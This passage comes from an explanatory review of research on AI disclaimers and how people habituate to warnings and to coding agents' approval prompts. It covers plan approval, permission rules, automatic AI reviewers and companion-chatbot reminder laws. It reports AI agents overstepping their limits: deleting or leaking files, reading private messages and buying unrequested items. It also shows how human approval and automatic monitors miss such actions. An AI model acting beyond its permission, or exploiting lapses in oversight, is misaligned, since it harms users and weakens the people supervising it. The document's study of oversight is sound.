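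A model includes these messages in some answers and not in others, so they aren't standing disclaimers in the strict sense. They also don't necessarily mark the answers most likely to be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer to 52% of its answers about the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% for mammograms overall, which suggests that its disclaimers depended on how serious the case was. Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces, so their count leaves out any small print that a chatbot's website displays around its answers.

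Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in a later study, *Curbside Chatbots*. They asked 41 models for recommendations in 19 mental health cases and collected 35,055 answers. About 11% included a statement that the model was an AI, not a doctor, or not qualified to give medical advice, while 85% recommended consulting a professional. Disclaimers were more common when the question seemed to come from a patient or relative (14%) than from a clinician (6%). Rates also varied widely between models. Twenty-one included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

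The difference between the two totals is weak evidence that disclaimers have become more common again. Flathers and colleagues included some old models and asked only about mental health, where Sharma and colleagues had also found disclaimers to be fairly common. The two counts also differ for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health answers in the first count and only 4% to 24% in the second, depending on who seemed to be asking. The results evidently depend heavily on how the questions are worded and how disclaimers are counted.

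Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Neither count measured how users responded, so neither can show whether the missing disclaimers would have protected anyone. A disclaimer that changes with the case could at least indicate when a mistake would be dangerous, which a fixed sentence can't do.

### Whether the effect fades

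None of the experiments gives people long enough to get used to a disclaimer and then measures whether it still works. Kıyak's students saw the warning on three cases. The typical participant in Bo's experiment finished all four questions in under ten minutes. The sycophancy banner stayed on screen for one eight-turn conversation, and the database students' result comes from one question in one assignment.

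The first Deusto experiment lasted longer, with 60 decisions, and the warning's advantage was clearest in the second half. But participants read the warning only once, at the beginning. The result suggests that a single warning can keep people cautious for a whole session. It doesn't show what would have happened if the warning had appeared with all 60 recommendations.

People's experience outside the laboratory makes the results harder to interpret. The medical students may have seen ChatGPT's small print hundreds of times before the trial. If so, the warning could have failed because they had already habituated to it, because they already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, or because they gave its advice too little weight for a warning to matter. Under any of these explanations, students with and without the warning would change their diagnoses equally often.

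Comparing new and experienced users would be a simple first test. About 19% of Bo's participants used chatbots daily, and 30% rarely or never did. If disclaimers lose their effect with exposure, the disclaimer should have helped the infrequent users more. Bo and colleagues found that frequent users had a higher opinion of the advice but did not rely on it differently, which leaves open whether the disclaimer affected them less. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because people who use chatbots every day also differ from other people in age, skill and enthusiasm.

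Several researchers expect the effect to fade. Bo and colleagues warn that their disclaimer might not work in the long run, because users learn to ignore unfounded warnings. They are describing learned discounting rather than habituation. Their prediction is reasonable for a standing disclaimer on an accurate chatbot, since most of the answers that carry the disclaimer are right. Users could also become less cautious because the chatbot has served them well, even if they had never seen a disclaimer.

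To test whether repetition makes a disclaimer less effective, researchers would need to vary how often people see it while keeping their experience with the chatbot the same. Suppose new users follow 50% of a chatbot's wrong answers without a disclaimer and 40% with one. Three groups use the same chatbot for four weeks, and researchers plant some wrong answers in the last week. The table shows what they might find if the disclaimer no longer has any effect on people who saw it throughout.

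| Group | Wrong answers followed in week 4 if repetition is the cause | Wrong answers followed in week 4 if experience with the chatbot is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the disclaimer | 50% | 50% |
| Sees it from the first day | 50% | 50% |
| Sees it for the first time in week 4 | 40% | 50% |

If the disclaimer still works on the last group, who have used the chatbot for three weeks without it, then experience with the chatbot alone can't explain why it stopped working for the others. Researchers would still have to separate habituation from learned discounting, for example by showing a redesigned disclaimer to some users who have had long exposure to the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40%, they would need about 385 independent decisions in each group.

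No published experiment seems to have tested whether repetition weakens AI disclaimers. Such an experiment would be practical, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a chatbot experiment that lasted three weeks. For now, the best evidence is indirect and comes from the security warnings on students' phones.

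## Repeated approval requests from AI agents

Habituation is easier to study with an AI agent's approval requests than with a standing disclaimer, which people can ignore without leaving any trace. Each request pauses the work until a person decides, and the software can record every decision. Researchers can then compare a person's early decisions with later ones.

### One coding session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the sales tax on an online shop's invoices. Like many agents, this one asks for approval before running each command, whether or not anything seems wrong. The session might go like this.

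| Request | What the developer can tell from it |
|---|---|
| Search the project for the tax calculation | Harmless, because searching changes nothing |
| Run the project's tests | Familiar and almost always harmless |
| Change one line of the calculation | Easy to judge if the prompt shows the old and new lines |
| Run the tests again | Same as before |
| Run the setup script | Looks routine, but the script could do anything |
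| Run the tests again | Same as before |
| Delete the folder "output" | Fine if it holds temporary files, a disaster if it holds the only copies of last year's invoices |

The developer can approve each request, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands. Approving the first six without reading them would probably do no harm. But the seventh appears in the same box with the same buttons, and someone who has just clicked "Allow" six times may well click it again without reading the request.

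Reading an approval request doesn't always help the user judge it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, show a real prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and it requested permission to run a dense script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, replaced the word and searched the result. One button would have stopped Codex from asking about the editing command again, so it could have edited other files the same way without approval. A survey of agent designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

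### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

The most detailed record of how approval changes over time comes from reviews of pull requests, which are sets of changes that an agent can propose to a shared project when it finishes a task. A human reviewer then approves the pull request, comments on it or asks for changes. Unlike someone answering prompts in the middle of a session, the reviewer sees the finished code and can take as long as they like.

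Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Together they made 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The typical reviewer made 17, and 52 people made 50 or more. The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups, from reviewers' earliest to their latest.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
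|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the number of comments fell by 22%. Approval rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This smaller increase is more reliable because the researchers confirmed it by comparing each reviewer with themselves, whereas the latest tenth may include more reviews by the busiest people. About 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve, and 28% became less likely.

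Yu and colleagues also checked whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, using 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. General leniency would have raised approval rates for both kinds of code, but only the rate for agents' code rose, from 30.7% of reviews in January to 41.7% in July. The rate for human code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, when it was about ten points below the rate for agents' code.

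This comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares months rather than individual reviewers. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of code, only 26 reviewed enough agent code in both periods to show how their own approval rates changed. The fall in approval of human-written code also needs an explanation. If developers were handing easy work to agents and keeping the hard work, approval would rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers judged both as before. The typical size of agents' pull requests hardly changed, which is slight evidence against this, but size is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

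### Trust, workload or habituation

Approval may have risen because the agents improved, since their makers updated them during the study. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of reviewers' experience from that of time and found that approval followed experience more closely. But they analyzed each reviewer separately, and a person's experience grows with time, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by about nine or ten points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. A single improved agent is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise, but all of them may have improved.

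Another possibility is that reviewers were approving code with little scrutiny to clear a backlog. The median time between the submission of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier half to 13.5 in their later half. However, this figure includes waiting time and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Reviews that came after a longer wait were also not significantly more likely to end in approval.

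Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because of how reviewers' commenting changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same didn't comment less. The researchers argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more code but still inspect it as closely.

That argument isn't convincing. Better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and reviewers who send code back usually have to explain why, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose, whatever the cause. Checking less closely is also sensible when errors become rarer. Yu and colleagues describe habituation as reduced effort after repeated good experiences, which is closer to learned discounting than to habituation in the strict sense.

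The study's biggest gap is that it didn't measure code quality. Reviewers were right to approve more of the later pull requests if those contained fewer faults, but if the faults were just as common, reviewers were letting more of them through. Researchers could start to settle this by counting the faults found after approval. Even in the latest tenth, fewer than half of the reviews ended in approval, so most reviewers were not approving everything they saw.

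### Clicking through familiar prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts it shows them while it works. This figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more prompts.

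The decline fits habituation, but testers who had answered 50 prompts had also been working longer and had learned that the prompts were usually harmless. Repetition within the session can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. They may have brought the habit from other work, not understood the command, or not cared because they were working on practice projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was comparing the testers with its own automatic reviewer.

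Programmers' accounts suggest a mixture of causes. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. One interviewee paid attention at first but "stopped caring" when the agent kept asking for similar permissions, which sounds like habituation. Another often approved requests because they were rushing to deliver something, which is closer to overload. A third complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

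In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people believe they are saving their attention for riskier requests. The result for the dangerous command in Anthropic's test suggests that they may overestimate how well this works.

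Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Being aware of the risk was evidently not enough to make people read the prompts either. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

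Other users stop the prompts altogether. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Automatic approval was a contributing cause in 80 of them. Users had accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. These reports can't show how common the practice is, since people seldom report sessions in which nothing goes wrong. In Anthropic's usage data, which give a better idea, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

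### Watching instead of approving

People who turn off approval prompts may still oversee the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

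The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that new users start with manual approval because it is the default. A simpler explanation is that people who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, while those who have turned off the requests have to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were watching no more closely. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be enthusiasts, and may have worked differently from the start.

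Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic used its own AI to classify a sample of them and found that 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

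Watching an agent work probably works well for mistakes that unfold over several minutes, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program. A person has time to notice and stop the agent, and can usually reverse the change. Watching works less well for a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. In that case, an approval request may be the last chance to prevent the loss.

Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and presumably do both on different tasks.

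The evidence therefore supports the view that experienced users have really changed their strategy for keeping an agent on task, but not that the new strategy prevents sudden damage. To test this directly, researchers could plant a harmful action in the sessions of experienced users who had turned off approval and count how many stopped it in time.

### Restricted environments and changes people can undo

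If people don't read most approval requests, developers can try to reduce the number needed. One method is a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can work freely but can't reach anything outside. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. A sandbox also takes work to set up, and it protects people only if they set its boundaries correctly.

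Another way to reduce approval requests is to let the agent make changes that a person can undo. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined among agents built on its models appeared irreversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It asks for permission only when the agent tries to access something outside the project, such as a password file, because reading a secret can't be undone.

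The researchers tested this on 112 simple file tasks. Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often (99% and 98%). They also gave it 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted files. After seeing a list of what had changed, the agent reversed the damage itself in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes, which remained in the temporary area, where a person could still reject them. But a program answered the prompts in these tests, so they did not measure how many people would have spotted the damage in a final review. People could come to approve long lists of changes without reading them, as they do with repeated prompts.

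### Approving a plan

Some agents ask people to approve a plan before starting work. In the tax example, the agent might propose to correct the calculation, add a test and clear out old files. The developer could then object to the last step before any command ran. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

This suggests that people read plans more closely, perhaps because plans are written in ordinary language and appear less often. But people may also have more reason to reject a plan, since they may prefer another reasonable way to do the task. The figures don't measure whether approving plans prevents more harm. A plan to "clear out old files" also doesn't specify which folder the agent will delete, so the developer may still need to approve the deletion command.

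### Rules written in advance

People can also decide beforehand what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant as it attempted 18 actions during a day of emails and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

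One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Automatic review | Wrote rules |
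|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when people had to approve each action, after statistical adjustment. The main reason is that people seldom used the rules to decide in advance whether an action could run. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at the prompt, and 15 ran automatically.

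It isn't clear why people who wrote rules approved so much more. Some had already used "never" to block actions they disliked, so the remaining prompts would have been more acceptable to them. This explains at most part of the difference, because the approval rate is still about 58% when those blocked actions are counted as refusals, well above the other groups. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

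Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since a traveller might want a lounge pass they hadn't asked for. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will judge each request more carefully if they receive fewer.

Experienced programmers also write rules, but often very broad ones. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool that turned people's past approvals into rules could make their least careful decisions permanent.

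### Letting software review the requests

In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. A separate AI model checks the agent's actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. In the test with paid testers, this system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

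The automatic reviewer did less well on real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 such actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes automatic review as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off the prompts, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully. It advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

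## How often to warn

A warning that appears with every answer or before every command soon becomes easy to ignore. One remedy is to warn people only when an answer is likely to be wrong. For this to work, the system has to identify doubtful answers, and people have to pay more attention to warnings when they are rare. People also must not take the absence of a warning as a guarantee that an answer is correct, and any harm from errors that appear without a warning must be tolerable.

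### A strict warning and a lenient one

The earlier example used a lenient warning, which caught 80% of the errors but also flagged 20% of the right answers. A strict warning on the same 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, might catch 50% of the errors but flag only 2% of the right answers.

| | Strict warning | Lenient warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Right answers flagged | about 20 | 196 |
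| Total warnings | about 30 | 212 |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 34% | 7.5% |
| Errors without a warning | 10 | 4 |

If users check every flagged answer and always find the error, the lenient warning prevents 16 errors and the strict one prevents 10. If they act only on the strict warnings, those still prevent 10 errors, but the lenient ones prevent none.

Real users probably fall in between. If they matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, as most of Bliss's students did, they would check about a third of the strict warnings and catch three or four errors. They would check 7.5% of the lenient warnings and catch about one.

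The lenient warning prevents more errors if people check its flags at more than 62.5% (10/16) of the rate at which they check the strict warning's flags. For example, someone who checks 80% of the strict warning's flags would have to check more than half of the lenient warning's flags.

The lenient warning also takes more time. Its 182 additional flags catch six more errors, or one for every 30 checks. If a check takes a minute, the additional checks save time only if an error wastes more than half an hour. If an error wastes ten minutes, checking every strict warning saves 70 minutes in total, while checking every lenient warning loses 52.

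The lenient warning is therefore better when errors can do serious harm and someone will reliably do the checking, such as a pharmacist whose job is to review every flagged prescription. It's also better when software can do the first check, because a program can look up 212 references without starting to skip any.

### Whether the system knows which answers are doubtful

A designer can't always turn a lenient warning into a strict one by raising its threshold. In the example, the strict warning separates right answers from wrong ones better than the lenient one does (a d′ of about 2.1, compared with 1.7). If the suspicion scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread, the lenient warning would catch 7 of the 20 errors once its threshold was raised enough to flag only 2% of right answers, compared with 10 for the strict warning.

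Many systems would do worse. Under the same assumptions, a warning based on the internal confidence of the older models that Steyvers and colleagues tested would catch only about 3 of the 20 errors if it flagged 2% of right answers. About 13% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

Newer models do far better on some tasks. A warning would catch 17 of the 20 errors and raise about three false alarms at the rates Claude Opus 4.7 achieved on unsupported claims in peer reviews, so a designer would have little need to choose between strict and lenient warnings. But GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence above 90%, which leaves little room to set a useful threshold. Whether selective warning is feasible therefore depends on the model and the task.

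A warning based on a model's own confidence also misses errors made with high confidence. If the model writes those answers in a confident tone, the reader gets neither a warning nor a hedge.

### Whether people pay more attention when there is less to read

Some evidence from other fields suggests that people pay more attention to warnings when they receive fewer of them. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more per visit, though the study couldn't establish the cause. But in Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules for an AI assistant received fewer approval requests and approved more of the actions they hadn't asked for.

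A more direct experiment reduced the amount of advice instead of the number of warnings. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI system declines to answer. Technical research on abstention has concentrated on when a system should decline.

The study's 455 American participants each made eight financial decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 or which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

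The AI gave one group advice every time, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the third to sixth decisions. The researchers chose those two decisions at random, although they had told participants that the AI would give advice only when it would be highly valuable. The advice was always good in both groups, so better advice can't explain any difference between them. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

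They classed the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest as experts. The table gives the results for the last two decisions.

| Participants | AI's earlier behaviour | Followed advice | Final answers that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Always advised | 38.2% | 78% |
| Self-rated experts | Sometimes abstained | 53.3% | 87% |
| Others | Always advised | 73.4% | 90% |
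| Others | Sometimes abstained | 68.1% | 85% |

Abstention raised experts' acceptance of advice by 15.1 percentage points and lowered other participants' acceptance by 5.3. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted to abstention, so their opinion of their own skill seems to have mattered more. The gain in experts' final answers was partly luck, since experts in the abstention group also made better first choices on these questions (71% good, compared with 65%).

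Abstention seems to have worked by preventing a decline in how often experts followed advice. When experts had first chosen a bad option, those who always received advice followed it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those who experienced abstention, the rate rose from 60.6% before the first abstention to 67.2% afterwards. The later gap of about 26 points between the groups was statistically significant, but the decline in the first group was only borderline (p = 0.08), and the comparison uses just 182 decisions.

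Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another, which is a form of overload. Experts rated the mental effort of using the AI at 2.64 out of 5 when it always gave advice and 2.14 when it sometimes abstained, while other participants gave the same rating either way. But in the researchers' own analysis, reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the experts' increased acceptance, so most of the increase needs another explanation.

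Participants may have learned to discount the AI's advice. Over the first six decisions, the AI that always advised contradicted them about three times on average, compared with once for the AI that abstained. In some of those cases, the participant had already made a good choice and the AI advised switching to the other good option. A confident expert could easily take that as a sign of a bad advisor. The researchers found no evidence that experts followed less advice when they had been contradicted more often, but there were only 55 experts in that group.

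Abstention also had a drawback, because it withheld good advice. On the third to sixth decisions, 83% of final answers were good in the abstention group, compared with 91% in the other group. The gap was largest among non-experts (84% compared with 93%). A system that abstained only when its advice was doubtful should do less harm than one that abstained at random.

The experiment suggests that confident users may remain more receptive to a system that interrupts them less, at least over 15 minutes. It provides no evidence of this for less confident users. It also leaves open how people would respond to fewer warnings, because abstaining from advice differs from omitting a warning. Users who see "No advice available" know they must decide for themselves. With selective warnings, the answers that appear without a warning include both those the system rates as good and the errors it has missed.

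### What people infer from silence

The best evidence on how people interpret a missing warning comes from research on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a "disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, a group that saw no tags rated the false headlines 0.220. Participants who saw tags rated the tagged headlines lower, at 0.187, but rated the untagged false headlines slightly higher, at 0.229. The researchers call this increase the *implied truth effect*.

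A second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political news online, used a large red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing each kind of headline.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
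| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% of participants thought that the unstamped ones had been checked and found true, even though the researchers had told them that unchecked headlines would also have no stamp. When true headlines could also have a stamp, only 16.0% made this mistake, and the implied truth effect disappeared.

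Some extra trust in unstamped headlines is reasonable. Half of the headlines were false, but only 4 of the 20 without a "FALSE" stamp were. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence will also believe a headline more when it has no warning. The harm is that readers also give this extra trust to false headlines that the fact-checkers missed.

Whether the warnings do more good than harm depends on what share of false headlines get one. In the second experiment, a stamp lowered sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, and the absence of one raised it by 6.4 points. These effects balance when 6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%, of false headlines have a stamp. This is close to the researchers' estimate of one third, though the ratings in the first experiment give about 21%. The researchers add that a missing stamp may have a weaker effect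 if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

If these figures applied to chatbots, the strict warning in the example would pass the test because it catches half the errors, while a warning that caught only 3 of 20 would fail.

Later research has mostly found the same effect with labels on AI-generated images, though it can be small. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of which contained images that AI had made or altered. Labelling three of those six lowered users' belief in the events shown in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations, and raised their belief in the events shown in the unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some AI images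 also made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on AI images were more likely to believe misleading claims that came with human-made images. Altay and Gilardi, cited in the paper, found no such spillover when they labelled headlines as AI-generated. Part of the problem may be that people misunderstood the labels, which describe how something was made. A human-made photograph can still accompany a false claim.

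There is much less evidence about how readers judge the parts of an AI answer that carry no warning. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights possible fallacies in online texts, and one person who tried it said that readers might assume the rest of the text was fine. But the first-person hedges tested by Kim and colleagues seemed to make people trust answers without them less, perhaps because a hedge draws attention to the system's limits, while a fact-checker's stamp suggests that someone competent has checked the whole list.

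The harm from false reassurance also depends on how much people checked before the warnings existed, and selective warnings are riskiest for the most careful users. Suppose a user checks 80% of a chatbot's answers and recognises every error in them, so she catches 16 of the 20 errors. With the strict warning, she checks every flagged answer and catches 10. She will catch fewer errors than before unless she also checks at least 60% of the unflagged answers, which would catch 6 of the other 10. Someone who used to check less than half of the answers will catch more errors than before if they check every flagged answer, even if they check no others.

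A chatbot could reduce the ambiguity by marking the answers it has checked against a source, as the "TRUE" stamps did for headlines. But people in the headline experiment became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp, so users might reject good answers the chatbot hadn't checked. And if most answers are right, most could end up with a "checked" mark, and users would see that mark almost as often as a standing disclaimer.

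### Errors that get through without a warning

The ten errors that the strict warning misses may be tolerable if they concern restaurant opening hours, but not if they concern drug doses. One solution is to set the probability threshold for each answer, making it lower when an error would do more harm. If checking an answer takes one minute, an error that would waste three minutes justifies a warning only if its probability is above one in three. For an error that would waste 10,000 minutes, the cutoff is one in 10,000.

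Basing warnings on the harm an error could cause, as well as its probability, makes better use of people's attention, but the system must then estimate both. Someone who asks about grapefruit may not mention taking a medicine that interacts with it. When the stakes are very high, nearly every answer would carry a warning, and people tend to ignore constant warnings, so a compulsory check makes more sense.

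### Reminders every three hours

Laws in two American states require reminders at a fixed frequency that a companion chatbot is not human. Companion chatbots are AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The reminders don't address whether the chatbot's answers are right, but they raise the same question of whether people keep noticing a scheduled message.

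New York's rule applies to all users. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of state law, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice is required at most once a day. The law firm Manatt explains in *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue.

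The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, requires operators to remind users they know are minors every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and to suggest a break. For everyone else, operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and the law sets no interval. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have required the reminders for all users. According to LexBlog, New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026.

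The three-hour interval matters only for very long conversations. A New Yorker who talks to a companion for seven hours without stopping must see the notice at the start and at least twice more. Someone who talks for an hour every evening must see it 365 times a year and might never reach the three-hour reminder. If that person becomes habituated, the daily notice is the more likely cause.

The New York legislator Alex Bores, who supports the reminders, says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know a chatbot is an AI but start treating it as human anyway. He argues that a reminder interrupts this process before some users become emotionally attached.

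Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew weren't human. People may even confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. The researchers also worry that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, adds that the best wording is unknown.

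The finding that users already know doesn't fully answer Bores, because an interruption could affect people without telling them anything new. Some evidence also goes against the idea that people open up more to a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which presenting a chatbot as human slightly increased what people disclosed, even when they knew it wasn't human. A reminder might therefore reduce disclosure a little, at least for some people.

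In the closest experiment, by Ibrahim and colleagues, a plain AI label had no detectable effect on how understood, validated and cared for people felt. But those participants had no history with the chatbot. No published trial seems to have studied timed reminders among people who have used an AI companion for months, so both the hoped-for benefit and the feared harm remain untested.

California's suggestion to take a break has a clearer rationale than the reminder that the chatbot is not human. A timer can show that a child has been chatting for three hours, when a break may be useful, but it can't detect whether someone is becoming attached.

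The same law requires a selective warning. The chatbot's safety protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. From July 2027, operators must report how many of these referrals they make each year. That figure alone won't show how many referrals were justified or how many people in danger never received one.

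## How strongly to warn

After deciding which answers deserve a warning, designers must choose how strong to make it. A warning's strength depends on its wording, how prominent it is, whether it interrupts the user, and how much effort the user must make before continuing. ChatGPT's small print is weak in all four respects, while a box that makes a doctor retype a drug dose before prescribing it is strong in at least the last two.

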